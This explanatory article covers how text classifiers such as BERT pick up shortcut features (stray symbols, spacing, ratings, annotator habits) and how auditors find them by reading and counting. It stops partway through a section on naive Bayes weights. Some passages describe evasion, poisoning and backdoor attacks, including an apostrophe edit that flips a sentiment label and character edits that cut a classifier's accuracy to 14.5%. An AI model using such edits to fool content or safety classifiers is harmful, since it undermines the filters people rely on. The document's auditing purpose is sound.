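# Shortcut features in text classifiers: how rare symbols, padding and other character-level artefacts are learned, exploited and found

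## How a text classifier turns characters into a label

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters label mail as wanted or unwanted, and sentiment classifiers label reviews as positive or negative. Other classifiers flag toxic comments, sort news by topic, or detect whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference). Developers usually train a classifier rather than write its rules by hand. They collect texts that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its output mostly agrees with those labels.

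Any feature of the training texts that correlates with a label can help a classifier match its predictions to the labels, even a feature irrelevant to the task, such as a stray symbol, leftover web markup or the length of the text. A classifier that depends on such a feature can do well on ordinary tests, but anyone who controls the input can change its prediction by changing that feature alone.

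Very small edits can change a label. In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) show a film review ending "the movie is without intent", which a sentiment classifier labelled negative. Adding an apostrophe to "without", to make "withou't", changed the label to positive. A human reader would see a typing error and understand the review the same way.

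The steps between the characters and the label explain how this can happen. This section uses BERT, which Google released in 2018, as its example because much of the research on shortcut features used BERT and its close relatives. Newer language models are far more capable, but most of the steps are similar.

### From characters to tokens

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first turns the text into a list of them. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its ID number.

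BERT's tokeniser first cleans the text by deleting control characters, reducing every kind of white space to single spaces and making each punctuation mark a separate token, according to Apache OpenNLP's documentation page *Class BertTokenizer*. For "uncased" models, it also converts capitals to lower case and removes accents. The model therefore never receives an invisible control character, but it does receive a comma as a separate unit, just like a word.

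The WordPiece algorithm then splits each remaining word into pieces. It takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start of the word, cuts there, and repeats on what is left, a rule that Song and Zhou (2021) describe as longest match first in *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System*. Common words are in the vocabulary whole. Hugging Face's course page *WordPiece tokenization* applies the rule with a toy vocabulary of ten entries. Five can begin a word ("b", "h", "p", "hu" and "hug"), and the other five, marked with a double hash, can only continue one ("##g", "##n", "##s", "##u" and "##gs"). The course works through "hugs" and "mug"; the other two rows below follow from the same rules.

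| Text | Tokens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| hugs | "hug", "##s" | "hug" is the longest match, and "##s" covers the rest |
| hu-gs | "hu", unknown, unknown | The hyphen splits the word; the toy vocabulary has no hyphen and no piece that begins a word with "g" |
| hug☃s | unknown | The snowman does not count as punctuation, so it stays inside the word, and no piece matches it |
| mug | unknown | No piece begins with "m" |

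BERT's real vocabulary has about 30,000 entries and includes the hyphen and all the English letters, so "hu-gs" would be split into several ordinary tokens and no unknown ones, though the token "hug" would still be lost. If a word contains even one character that WordPiece cannot match, as in the snowman row, the entire word is replaced with the unknown token, and the letters around the symbol are lost too. Because every unmatched symbol produces the same token, a BERT classifier cannot distinguish one such symbol from another, although it can learn to associate the unknown token with a label.

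Other tokenisers treat odd characters differently. Byte pair encoding, the most common method in current models, marks only the unfamiliar character as unknown and keeps its neighbours. Hugging Face's overview *Tokenization algorithms* explains that a variant which starts from the 256 possible values of a byte needs no unknown token. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses this variant, which turns a snowman into a short sequence of byte tokens that no other symbol produces. The same stray character can therefore cause one classifier to lose a whole word, while another receives it as a distinct symbol it can recognise.

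In the film review, "without" is common enough to be a single token. Inserting an apostrophe before the "t" makes the tokeniser split it into "withou", an apostrophe and "t". WordPiece then splits "withou" further because it is not a word. Formento and colleagues say that character edits generally work this way, by making the model process several unrelated tokens in place of the original one.

### Padding, truncation and the attention mask

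On its own, the review's last sentence, "the movie is without intent.", enters the model as eight tokens: five words, a full stop, and the special markers that the tokeniser adds at the start and end. Each token's ID selects a row from a large table of vectors. This vector is the token's *embedding*, and in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, it is a list of 768 numbers. The model also adds numbers that encode the token's position, because without them it would have no information about word order.

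Computers process texts in batches, and every text in a batch must have the same number of tokens, so shorter texts need padding. Hugging Face's *Glossary* gives an example with a sentence of eight tokens and another of nineteen. The software appends eleven padding tokens, each with the ID 0, to the shorter sentence. It also produces an attention mask, a list with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. The model uses this mask to leave the padded positions out of its computation.

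Long texts have to be cut. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and truncation deletes the rest. If a reviewer describes the plot for 600 words and gives a verdict in the last line, the classifier doesn't receive the verdict. Hugging Face's *Preprocessing data* demonstrates a typical set-up, in which the software pads each text to the length of the longest one in its batch and truncates at the model's maximum. The number of padding tokens in a review then depends on the other reviews in its batch.

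With a correct mask, that number should make no difference to the prediction, but not every model has one. A mask also doesn't protect against filler, meaning symbols or words that the writer adds without changing what the input means to a human reader. For example, the tokeniser treats a row of forty full stops at the end of a review as real text, though it may look like padding, and the mask has a 1 for each stop.

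### From vectors to a label

BERT-base passes the vectors through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted mixture of information from the positions in the text, and the mask sets the weight of padded positions to zero. After a few layers, the vector for "without" also carries information about "intent" and "movie". Self-attention treats an apostrophe like any other token, so an apostrophe can affect the vectors of all the words around it.

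For classification, only one of the final vectors counts, the one at the marker that opens the text. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, write it as **h** and compute the probability of each label *c* as

p(c | **h**) = softmax(W**h**).

W is a matrix with one row of 768 numbers per label. Multiplying it by **h** gives one raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if the review gets a logit of 2.0 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive", then *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*^0.5 about 1.65, so the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, and the classifier outputs "negative".

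With two labels, only the gap between the logits matters, and here it is 1.5. An edit reverses the label if it shifts the gap by more than 1.5 in favour of the other label, whether the shift comes from the word "awful" or from a punctuation mark.

### Training, fine-tuning and held-out data

The weights are the adjustable numbers in the layers, the embedding table and W. They are set in two rounds of training. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes the first round, pretraining, in which the model learns from unlabelled text and uses the context on both sides of a word. Its main task is to predict words that have been hidden. Because nobody has to label the text, the amount of it can be very large.

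Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to one task. Developers add the output layer W and continue training on labelled examples; a few thousand can be enough. For each example, the classifier computes its probabilities, and a loss function measures how far they are from the label that people gave. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so it does not depend on why the classifier gave that probability. For the review above, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.2, if the correct label is "negative", and about 1.7 if it is "positive". The training procedure adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then moves on to the next batch of examples.

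Sun and colleagues adjust all of BERT's weights together with W, which is what fine-tuning means in most work on text classifiers. Hugging Face's glossary defines the term more narrowly, as training a new output layer on top of frozen weights. The difference has some importance for rare symbols, because adjusting all the weights can shift the embedding of a symbol that occurs in a handful of training texts towards whatever label those texts have.

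Developers estimate how well a classifier will work by setting aside some of the labelled texts before training, usually at random, and measuring the share of them that the trained classifier labels correctly. This share is its held-out accuracy. Testing on unseen texts helps detect a classifier that has merely memorised its training texts. But a random split draws both parts from the same source, so a quirk in how the texts were collected will be present in both.

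### Artefacts and shortcut features

Such a quirk is an *artefact*: a pattern in a dataset that correlates with a label because of how people collected or annotated the data, not because of the task. For example, a company might take its positive reviews from one website and its negative reviews from another, and the first site's export might leave a vertical bar at the end of each text. The bar is an artefact, and it becomes a *shortcut feature* if a classifier trained on these reviews uses it to make predictions. A classifier can ignore an artefact in its training data, so finding one there does not prove that the model uses it.

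The word "awful" is also associated with negative reviews, but a classifier that relies on it is doing what its developers wanted, because adding the word can change the correct label. A human reader will usually judge a mild review to be more negative if someone adds "awful" to it, whereas adding a vertical bar doesn't change the reader's judgement. "Awful" can still mislead a classifier ("an awful lot of fun" is praise), and some features are borderline. An exclamation mark, for example, may express real enthusiasm or may just reflect the habits of one website's users.

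In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such cases from image recognition, language and other fields under the name *shortcut learning*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They grant that what counts as the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations.

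Their taxonomy sorts features by which texts they help classify. Among film reviews, the letter "e" occurs in nearly every one, so it is uninformative even on the training texts. The name of a reviewer who appears once in the training data is an overfitting feature because it helps with that one text but not with held-out ones. The vertical bar helps on the training and held-out texts but fails on reviews from a third website. The meaning of the review helps on all three sets.

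*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) surveys shortcut learning in language models, mainly fine-tuned ones with fewer than a billion weights, such as BERT. In one of its examples, natural language inference models tend to predict a contradiction whenever the input contains a word like "never" or "no". Many people now classify text without fine-tuning, by giving a large language model a few labelled examples in its prompt. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence of shortcuts in that setting.

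### Errors and attacks

Every classifier makes ordinary errors, such as labelling a sarcastic review by its literal meaning. A shortcut feature is harder to notice because it mostly produces correct predictions on familiar data, so a developer who reads through the classifier's mistakes on held-out texts may find no trace of it.

*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the documentation of TextAttack, a software library for attacking text classifiers, gives an example that counts ordinary errors separately from successful attacks. The classifier, a recurrent network of a type older than BERT, mislabelled 43 of 200 unaltered film reviews. TextAttack skipped those and made small character edits to the other 157, reversing the label of 128. This left 29 of the 200 reviews correctly labelled, so accuracy fell from 78.5% to 14.5%.

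That is a severe weakness, but it does not show that there are 128 shortcut features. The changed label alone does not show why the apostrophe in "withou't" worked. Apostrophes may have been associated with positive reviews in the training data, which would make the apostrophe a shortcut feature. It may equally have worked by breaking up a token that the negative prediction depended on, in which case a different break in the word might have had the same effect.

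An *evasion attack* changes an input after training so that the classifier gets it wrong, while a *poisoning attack* changes the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US standards institute NIST, lists spam filters among the early targets of both, with evasion demonstrated by 2004 and poisoning by 2008. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants a pattern in some training texts and later adds it to an input to trigger the wrong label. An artefact can create much the same vulnerability by accident. Anyone who discovers the vertical bar artefact can exploit it by typing that character, without access to the training data.

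How easily someone can discover a shortcut depends on their access to the classifier. With *white-box* access, an attacker sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would shift the logits. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs. Definitions vary. For Vassilev and colleagues, white-box attackers also know the training data, and black-box attackers may see confidence scores as well as labels. Formento and colleagues call an attack gray-box if the attacker can see the logits, and black-box only if the attacker cannot. The same terms apply to people who look for shortcuts in order to remove them. A company that audits its own classifier has white-box access, while a customer who rents one through a web service has to edit texts and see whether the label changes.

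## Surface regularities in labelled text, and how to find them by reading and counting

Someone who has the labelled training texts can look for artefacts without access to the classifier, even before one is trained. The search takes little more than a text editor and a short counting script. It goes faster with some idea of how artefacts get into datasets, because the same few causes recur.

### Where artefacts come from

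Often the classes come from different sources. ISOT, a corpus widely used in fake-news detection, pairs 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the string "(Reuters)" in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The subject field attached to each article was even more revealing. Two of its values appear only with genuine articles and the other six only with fake ones, so a classifier given only this field labelled every held-out article correctly.

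The difference between sources can be less obvious. SUBJ, a dataset for telling subjective sentences from objective ones, takes its subjective sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews and its objective ones from IMDb plot summaries. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, found that phrases like "this movie" were associated with the subjective label and phrases like "his wife" with the objective one. Neither phrase has much to do with subjectivity. They track the labels because reviewers write about the film itself, while plot summaries describe its characters.

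Software can leave different characters in each class even when the texts are of the same kind. Several benchmarks for detecting machine-written text compare abstracts from the preprint server arXiv with abstracts written by a language model. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that in two of these benchmarks every human abstract contained a double space, against about 2% of the machine-written ones. On one of them, checking for two spaces in a row separates human from machine text with 99% accuracy. A later benchmark built on the same data no longer had the double-space difference, but 90.6% of its human abstracts contained line breaks, against 26.3% of the machine ones. In an unrelated dataset of paper introductions the pattern was reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the machine texts and none of the human ones. The association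 between line breaks and authorship therefore depends on how each dataset's builders processed their files, and doesn't hold in general.

HC3, a collection of questions with answers from people and from ChatGPT, has a similar flaw. Many of the human answers have a space before the full stop, and ChatGPT's do not. The tokeniser of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, uses different tokens for a full stop that follows a space and one attached to a word. According to *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023), a rule that labels a sentence human whenever it contains the first token reaches an F1 score of 82.12%. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly with the share of texts that should have been flagged and were; 100% is perfect.) The published score for a fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same test was 81.89%. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods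 for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) left two parts of HC3 out of its experiments because crawling had damaged them so badly that human texts were trivial to identify.

Scraped text is prone to surface regularities because nobody can read all of it. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) notes that clean-up is usually limited to removing markup and obviously broken examples. Reading samples by hand exposed consistent patterns of flawed text in summarisation datasets, and simple search expressions could isolate many of them.

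A few prolific writers can create a surface regularity, just as a faulty script can. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) reports that in 20 Newsgroups, a topic dataset made from messages to online discussion groups, some punctuation marks are more common in one topic because of the habits of the people who wrote there. A classifier can then use those marks as evidence of the topic.

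In film reviews, the label often comes from a rating that the reviewer also typed into the text. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) describes a review collection whose builders used the star rating in each review as its label and then deleted it from the text. Some reviews repeated the rating, and the filter missed the extra copies, which the builders removed in a later version. Reviews in the widely used IMDb sentiment dataset also contain numerical ratings, and changing them often flips a classifier's prediction, according to *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). A rating of "3/10" is real evidence that the reviewer disliked the film, but a classifier that relies on it may learn less from the rest of the text and may fail on reviews without a rating.

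### Artefacts that annotators write

People who write texts to order leave patterns too. The standard historical example is natural language inference, where a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). For the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The hypothesis alone should not reveal the label, but the classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label would have been right about 34% of the time. On two MultiNLI test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for guessing.

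The workers had found quick ways to finish the job. To write a contradiction, they added "no", "never" or "nobody", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this. SNLI's workers saw an example about two dogs running through a field, with model answers that included "There are animals outdoors" and one about puppies running "to catch a stick". Even the most predictive words were fairly uncommon, so the classifier's score came from many small patterns combined.

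Hypothesis length was also correlated with the label in SNLI. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments. Deleting words from a premise is an easy way to write something that follows from it, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

This can happen even when the same person writes the text for every label. In the story cloze task, a system chooses the right ending for a short story from two candidates, both written by the same author. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) reports that a linear classifier using features of style still scored 72.4%, close to the best systems of the time. People write in a different style when the task is to write a wrong ending rather than a right one.

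Training data written by language models has its own regularities. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting false statements in the answers of models that use software tools, originally had a class in which 99.0% of examples ended with "Would you like...". Two other classes were recognisable by length alone, because one contained answers with invented additions and the other contained answers with omissions. The builders found both patterns during their own checks and fixed them before release.

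### Inspecting a dataset by hand

The checks that would have caught most of these cases take no more than an afternoon on a moderately sized dataset. They should start from the uncleaned text.

1. Draw about a hundred random texts from each class and read them with the invisible characters displayed. An ordinary viewer hides the difference between a normal space and a non-breaking one. Python's `ascii` function prints line breaks, tabs and everything outside the basic English character set as codes, so a Cyrillic "а" no longer passes for a Latin "a". Replace ordinary spaces with a visible mark, such as a raised dot, to make double spaces stand out.
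2. List every character in the dataset and count how many texts in each class contain it. Counting texts instead of occurrences stops one review with a row of forty asterisks from looking like forty pieces of evidence. Then do the same for pairs of adjacent characters, for the first and last few characters of each text, and for bands of length.
3. Sort the list by how unevenly each entry divides between the classes.
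4. Read a sample of the texts behind the top entries, with enough context to see what the character is doing there.
5. Trace each imbalance to a cause in the collection process, such as a source, a script, a writer or an instruction to annotators.

Pairs of characters matter because the flaws in the arXiv benchmarks and in HC3 would barely show up in a list of single characters. Almost every text contains spaces and full stops, so only the combinations, two spaces together or a space before a full stop, separate the classes.

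Finding the cause of an artefact shows whether it left other traces in the text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy measured the lines of the human abstracts and found a median length of 76 characters, which fits the old convention of wrapping text at 80 columns. The machine abstracts had come from a model's API as single unwrapped blocks. Deleting the double spaces is therefore not enough, because the remaining line breaks still distinguish the human abstracts from the machine ones.

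Reading and counting reveal different patterns. Suppose a symbol occurs in 40 of 5,000 positive reviews, or 0.8%. Someone who reads a random sample of 100 positive reviews has about a 45% chance (0.992^100) of never seeing it, while a count over all 5,000 is certain to include it. But a counting script finds only the kinds of pattern its author thought to count, whereas a reader may notice that one class seems to consist of press releases.

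Duplicate texts can inflate the counts, so it helps to remove them first. Verma found 6,026 duplicate article bodies among ISOT's fake articles and only 225 among the genuine ones. The tokeniser may also remove a character before the text reaches the model, so it is worth repeating the inventory on the tokens. Because tokenisers differ, an artefact that puts one classifier at serious risk may be unavailable to another. RoBERTa's tokeniser preserves line breaks and repeated spaces, while the one in DeBERTa-v3, another relative of BERT, discards them. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models on the three arXiv datasets, RoBERTa's F1 was at least 0.995 on each and DeBERTa's was between 0.687 and 0.773.

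### Measuring an imbalance

The entries at the top of the inventory depend on the statistic used to sort it. The table below uses invented counts for a dataset of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews.

| Feature | Positive texts | Negative texts | Odds ratio | z | PMI with "positive" (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare symbol | 40 | 8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.0017 |
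| Symbol seen once | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| Comma | 2,700 | 2,300 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 0.11 | 0.0046 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a positive label among texts with the feature, divided by the odds among texts without it. The odds are 40 to 8, or 5, for the 48 texts with the rare symbol, and 4,960 to 4,992, or 0.99, for the rest, so the ratio is about 5.0. It measures the strength of the association but not the amount of evidence for it, so a symbol that appears in only one text gets an infinite score if that text is positive.

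The z-statistic adds the amount of evidence. If the symbol had nothing to do with the label, its 48 texts should split about evenly, because the classes are equally large. The formula is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p̂ is the observed share of positive texts among those with the symbol, p₀ the expected share and n the number of texts with the symbol. Here p̂ is 40/48, or 0.833, p₀ is 0.5 and n is 48. The numerator is 0.333 and the denominator 0.072, so z is about 4.6. An even split would produce a value that high about twice in a million tries. The comma gets a higher z than the rare symbol, although 54% of its texts are positive and 46% negative, because 5,000 texts make even a slight tilt hard to attribute to chance.

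Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the label remains once the feature is known. With two equally common labels, the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. It drops to 0.65 bits among the 48 texts with the symbol and stays very close to 1 bit among the 9,952 without it. The conditional entropy is the average of these two values, weighted by the number of texts in each group, and comes to 0.9983 bits. The reduction from 1 bit, about 0.0017, is the *mutual information* between symbol and label.

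That average is tiny because hardly any texts contain the symbol. A rule that predicted "positive" whenever the symbol appeared, and "negative" otherwise, would be right for 50.3% of the dataset. But the average applies only if the symbol is as rare in use as it was in the data. An attacker can put it into every text, so the relevant figure for an attack is the 0.65 bits, or the five-to-one odds behind it. Low mutual information is therefore not a good reason to dismiss an entry when auditing a dataset for rare symbols.

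Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a feature and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. Texts that are positive and contain the symbol make up 0.4% of the dataset. If the symbol and the label were unrelated, the figure would be 0.48% × 50%, or 0.24%, so the PMI is the base-2 logarithm of 0.4/0.24, which is 0.74. The symbol seen once scores higher, at 1.00. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, identify this as the weakness of ranking by PMI alone, because the top of the list fills up with features that appear only once in the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with it by adding 100 to every count before computing PMI. In the table's example, 40 and 8 become 140 and 108, while 1 and 0 become 101 and 100. The scores drop to 0.18 and 0.01, which puts the two symbols in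 a more sensible order.

### Correcting for thousands of candidates

A z of 4.6 would be very strong evidence of a link to the label for a single symbol chosen in advance, but an inventory tests every symbol. With 10,000 symbols unrelated to the label, a threshold that chance crosses 1% of the time produces about 100 false alarms, and sorting by imbalance moves them to the top of the list.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 1,000 characters tested against each of two labels, an overall rate of 1% becomes 0.000005 per test. The rare symbol passes, with a p-value of about 0.000002. Gardner and colleagues examined about 28,000 words in SNLI. For that many candidates the threshold is roughly 0.0000004, and the same symbol with the same counts would fail. The symbol is no safer in the second case, but testing more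 candidates produces more strong associations by chance, so each candidate needs stronger evidence to pass.

The correction makes rare symbols harder to detect. If a symbol occurs in n texts and all of them are positive, the probability of that by chance is 0.5 to the power of n. With 2,000 tests, a symbol must occur in at least 18 texts to pass the threshold, even if they all have the same label. Chance imbalances are common among rarer symbols, and a classifier may still learn them. The practical way to check these symbols is to read the texts, which takes minutes.

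A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it accepts. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises along the list. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine it with Fisher's exact test, which computes the probability directly from the four counts and so remains accurate when some are very small. They also require each association to recur in a separate part of the data. In MultiNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with the contradiction label, but they point out that this alone does not show that a model trained on the data relies on the word.

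All of these tests treat the texts as independent. If one reviewer wrote 35 of the 40 positive texts with the symbol, the evidence is closer to a handful of independent cases than to 48. Where the data include author names, counting authors instead of texts gives a more realistic figure. The film-review collection described in *Datasheets for Datasets* includes at most 20 reviews per author for each label, which limits the problem without removing it.

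### Should any single feature predict the label?

A statistical test can establish that a feature goes with a label, but not whether it should. Gardner and colleagues argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single feature should carry any information about the label, so every simple correlation is spurious. They call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*. Their example is the word "amazing", which is more common in positive film reviews but can also be negated or used sarcastically. A competent speaker works out what the whole sentence means rather than relying on that word.

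Gardner and colleagues also model how correlations get into such data. In their model, a collector draws texts from an ideal, balanced source. Whenever a text has the feature and a negative label, the collector rejects it with probability r and draws again. Among the remaining texts with the feature, the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − r). With no rejection, it is one half. With r at 0.8, it is 0.833, the same as in the rare-symbol example. There, the collector would have rejected 32 of 40 negative texts with the symbol and kept 8. Real collectors don't deliberately reject texts this way, and Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of the outcome.

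Under the model, collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 0.833 and only makes the skew easier to detect. Ten times as many texts would raise the z from 4.6 to 14.6. A random sample of about a quarter of SNLI has far fewer detectable artefacts than the whole dataset, which fits this pattern. A small dataset with few significant features may therefore be as skewed as a large one with many.

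The argument is convincing for inference, because whether "cat" or "sleeping" appears in a hypothesis should not settle whether a premise supports it. It is harder to apply to sentiment. Under the definition, "awful" and "terrific" are artefacts, and a test on film reviews would rank them among the strongest. Yet Gardner and colleagues concede that such words are useful for sorting reviews. They regard them as a distraction only if the aim is to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. According to Friedman and colleagues, the linguist and computer scientist Jacob Eisenstein replied in 2022 that correlations between words and labels arise naturally in most classification tasks, and that deciding which ones are harmful takes knowledge of the subject.

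Eisenstein's position is more workable for someone building a classifier. The z-statistic is useful for producing a list of candidates, and the competency argument is a good reason to distrust the assumption that every predictive word belongs there. But the builder still has to ask whether the feature would change a careful reader's judgement. A double space would not in any ordinary task, so the two sides hardly disagree about character-level artefacts.

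Comparing datasets can help to sort the list. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) reason that "good" should matter in reviews of films, restaurants and kitchenware, while "Spielberg" should matter only in reviews of films. The comparison also wrongly flags "delicious", which is a valid sign of a positive restaurant review but is rare in film reviews, so they add a check with synonyms. Ravuru and Srivastava raise the more basic objection that the method works only if the artefact is missing from at least one of the datasets, and datasets built with the same annotation procedure tend to share their flaws.

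### Training on punctuation and spacing alone

Many weak clues can add up even when each individual count looks harmless. A *partial-input test* checks for this by training a classifier on a part of each example that should not be enough to solve the task. Two such tests are Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier and Verma's classifier that received only the subject field.

One way to test for character-level artefacts is to replace each run of letters or digits with the same placeholder, keeping the punctuation, spaces and line breaks, and then train any simple classifier on the result. The baseline for its held-out accuracy is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Repeating the run with shuffled labels guards against mistakes in the set-up. When Verma shuffled the labels in the ISOT audit, the classifier ranked a random fake article above a random genuine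 one 49.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy reduced each text to 27 numbers, such as average sentence length, the rates of individual punctuation marks and the rate of line breaks, and gave these to a logistic regression, a very simple classifier. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) ranged from 0.833 to 0.997 across ten datasets of scientific writing. On the three arXiv datasets it did better than DeBERTa and two detectors that need no training on the task, whose best score was 0.868. RoBERTa, whose tokeniser preserves spacing, did at least as well as the logistic regression.

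To find the cause, they kept only four formatting features: line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. On the arXiv datasets, these four ranked a random human text and a random machine text correctly at least 94% of the time. Standardising the formatting lowered the score of the full set of 27 features by 0.20 to 0.27 on those datasets, and by less than 0.03 on the other seven.

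Three of those seven had almost no differences in formatting, yet the 27 numbers still gave scores between 0.83 and 0.94. The main reason was a difference in average word length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard as a real feature of machine prose and so a legitimate clue for a detector. Like a high z, a high partial-input score shows that the labels can be predicted from the surface of the text, but someone still has to decide whether they should be.

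A low score is weaker evidence, because the rare symbol in the table could raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, which would disappear in the noise. A test that pools all unusual characters into one rate would dilute the effect further. Partial-input tests suit regularities that run through a whole dataset, but a character inventory is better for finding those confined to a few dozen texts. Neither method will find a symbol that predicts the label only when it appears next to a particular word.

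### Patterns longer than one token

Some artefacts, such as ratings in film reviews, have a fixed shape but variable content. "4/10", "3 out of 10" and "my grade: D" have few characters in common, and "4" occurs in plenty of reviews without being a rating. Counting pairs and triples of tokens catches the most frequent versions but splits the rest into many entries, each too rare to pass a corrected significance test.

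Friedman and colleagues address this with grammar induction, which learns a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules, from text instead of having people write it by hand. One rule might turn the symbol RATING into NUMBER, a slash and "10", and others might turn NUMBER into "3" or "4". Each rule has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of all the rules used to build a sentence gives the probability of that derivation. The researchers set the number of symbols to 96, and a training procedure adjusts the rule probabilities to make the sentences in the dataset as probable as it can. This stage doesn't use the labels, so each symbol has the same meaning in every class.

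The grammar then gives the most likely tree for each sentence. Friedman and colleagues treat every branch that ends in words as a candidate feature and rank the candidates by their mutual information with the label. They group the best features by the grammar symbol at the top of the branch, so that a person can read a short list of categories instead of a long list of phrases.

On IMDb, a single symbol in the grammar generated ratings of all kinds, including letter grades and stars. One group of low ratings occurred in 429 training reviews, 96.8% of them negative, and a group of high ratings occurred in 486, 98.8% of them positive. The grammar also picked out phrases like "90 minutes", which few people would have thought to check. These appeared in 1,412 reviews, 77% of them negative, presumably because people mention a film's length when they resent it.

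A *synchronous* grammar builds both sentences of a pair from one tree and aligns their words. One pattern it extracted from SNLI replaces the subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman". Of the 1,235 cases with this pattern, 91% were labelled contradiction. Counting single words cannot capture this pattern, because it depends on how the two sentences relate.

The method is slow, though. Its computing time grows with the cube of a sentence's length or, for sentence pairs, with the product of the cubes of both lengths. Friedman and colleagues therefore had to leave out the longer pairs, about 20% of SNLI. They also converted the text to lower case and limited the vocabulary to 20,000 words, which erases capitals and turns most rare symbols into the same unknown token, so grammar induction in this form can complement a character inventory but can't replace it.

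### What reading and counting miss

Counting finds a shortcut most easily when the shortcut is a particular character or word. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, distinguish shortcuts based on particular words from shortcuts of style and of concept. Style covers how formal a text is or whose prose it resembles. Concept covers what the text discusses, as when reviews that praise a beer's aroma also tend to rate its feel in the mouth highly. No character or word is confined to formal reviews, so a difference in formality appears only as small changes in the counts of hundreds of characters and words.

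Patterns in writing style can mislead a classifier as badly as a stray symbol. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rewrite restaurant and shop reviews so that higher ratings went with more formal prose. After fine-tuning on these reviews, BERT predicted the five-point rating correctly for 61% of test reviews with the same pattern and for 42% when they reversed the pattern.

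Even word-level differences can be too numerous for an auditor to list and remove. After Verma removed the Reuters tags, the subject field and the duplicates from ISOT, a linear classifier still reached an F1 of 0.981. Its strongest clues were publishing conventions: "said" and the names of weekdays for the news agency, and "video" and "featured image" for the websites. Verma then deleted the thousand words with the greatest influence on the classifier and retrained it. The F1 was still 0.926, so the publishers remained easy to tell apart.

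## How training turns a regularity into a decision rule

An artefact in the training data affects predictions only once training has given it some weight. Training a large neural network does this by adjusting millions of parameters at once, while an older type of classifier assigns the weight with arithmetic that a person can check by hand.

### A symbol's weight in a naive Bayes classifier

A naive Bayes classifier, long a standard spam filter, treats every token as a separate piece of evidence. Its training consists only of counting. If the two classes have equally many texts and equally many tokens in total, the weight of a token is

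weight = log((occurrences in positive texts + 1) / (occurrences in negative texts + 1)),

using natural logarithms. The added ones, known as add-one smoothing, keep the weight finite when a token never occurs in one of the classes. To classify a text, the program adds up the weights of its tokens. The sum s is the log-odds of the positive label, and 1/(1 + e^−s) is its probability.

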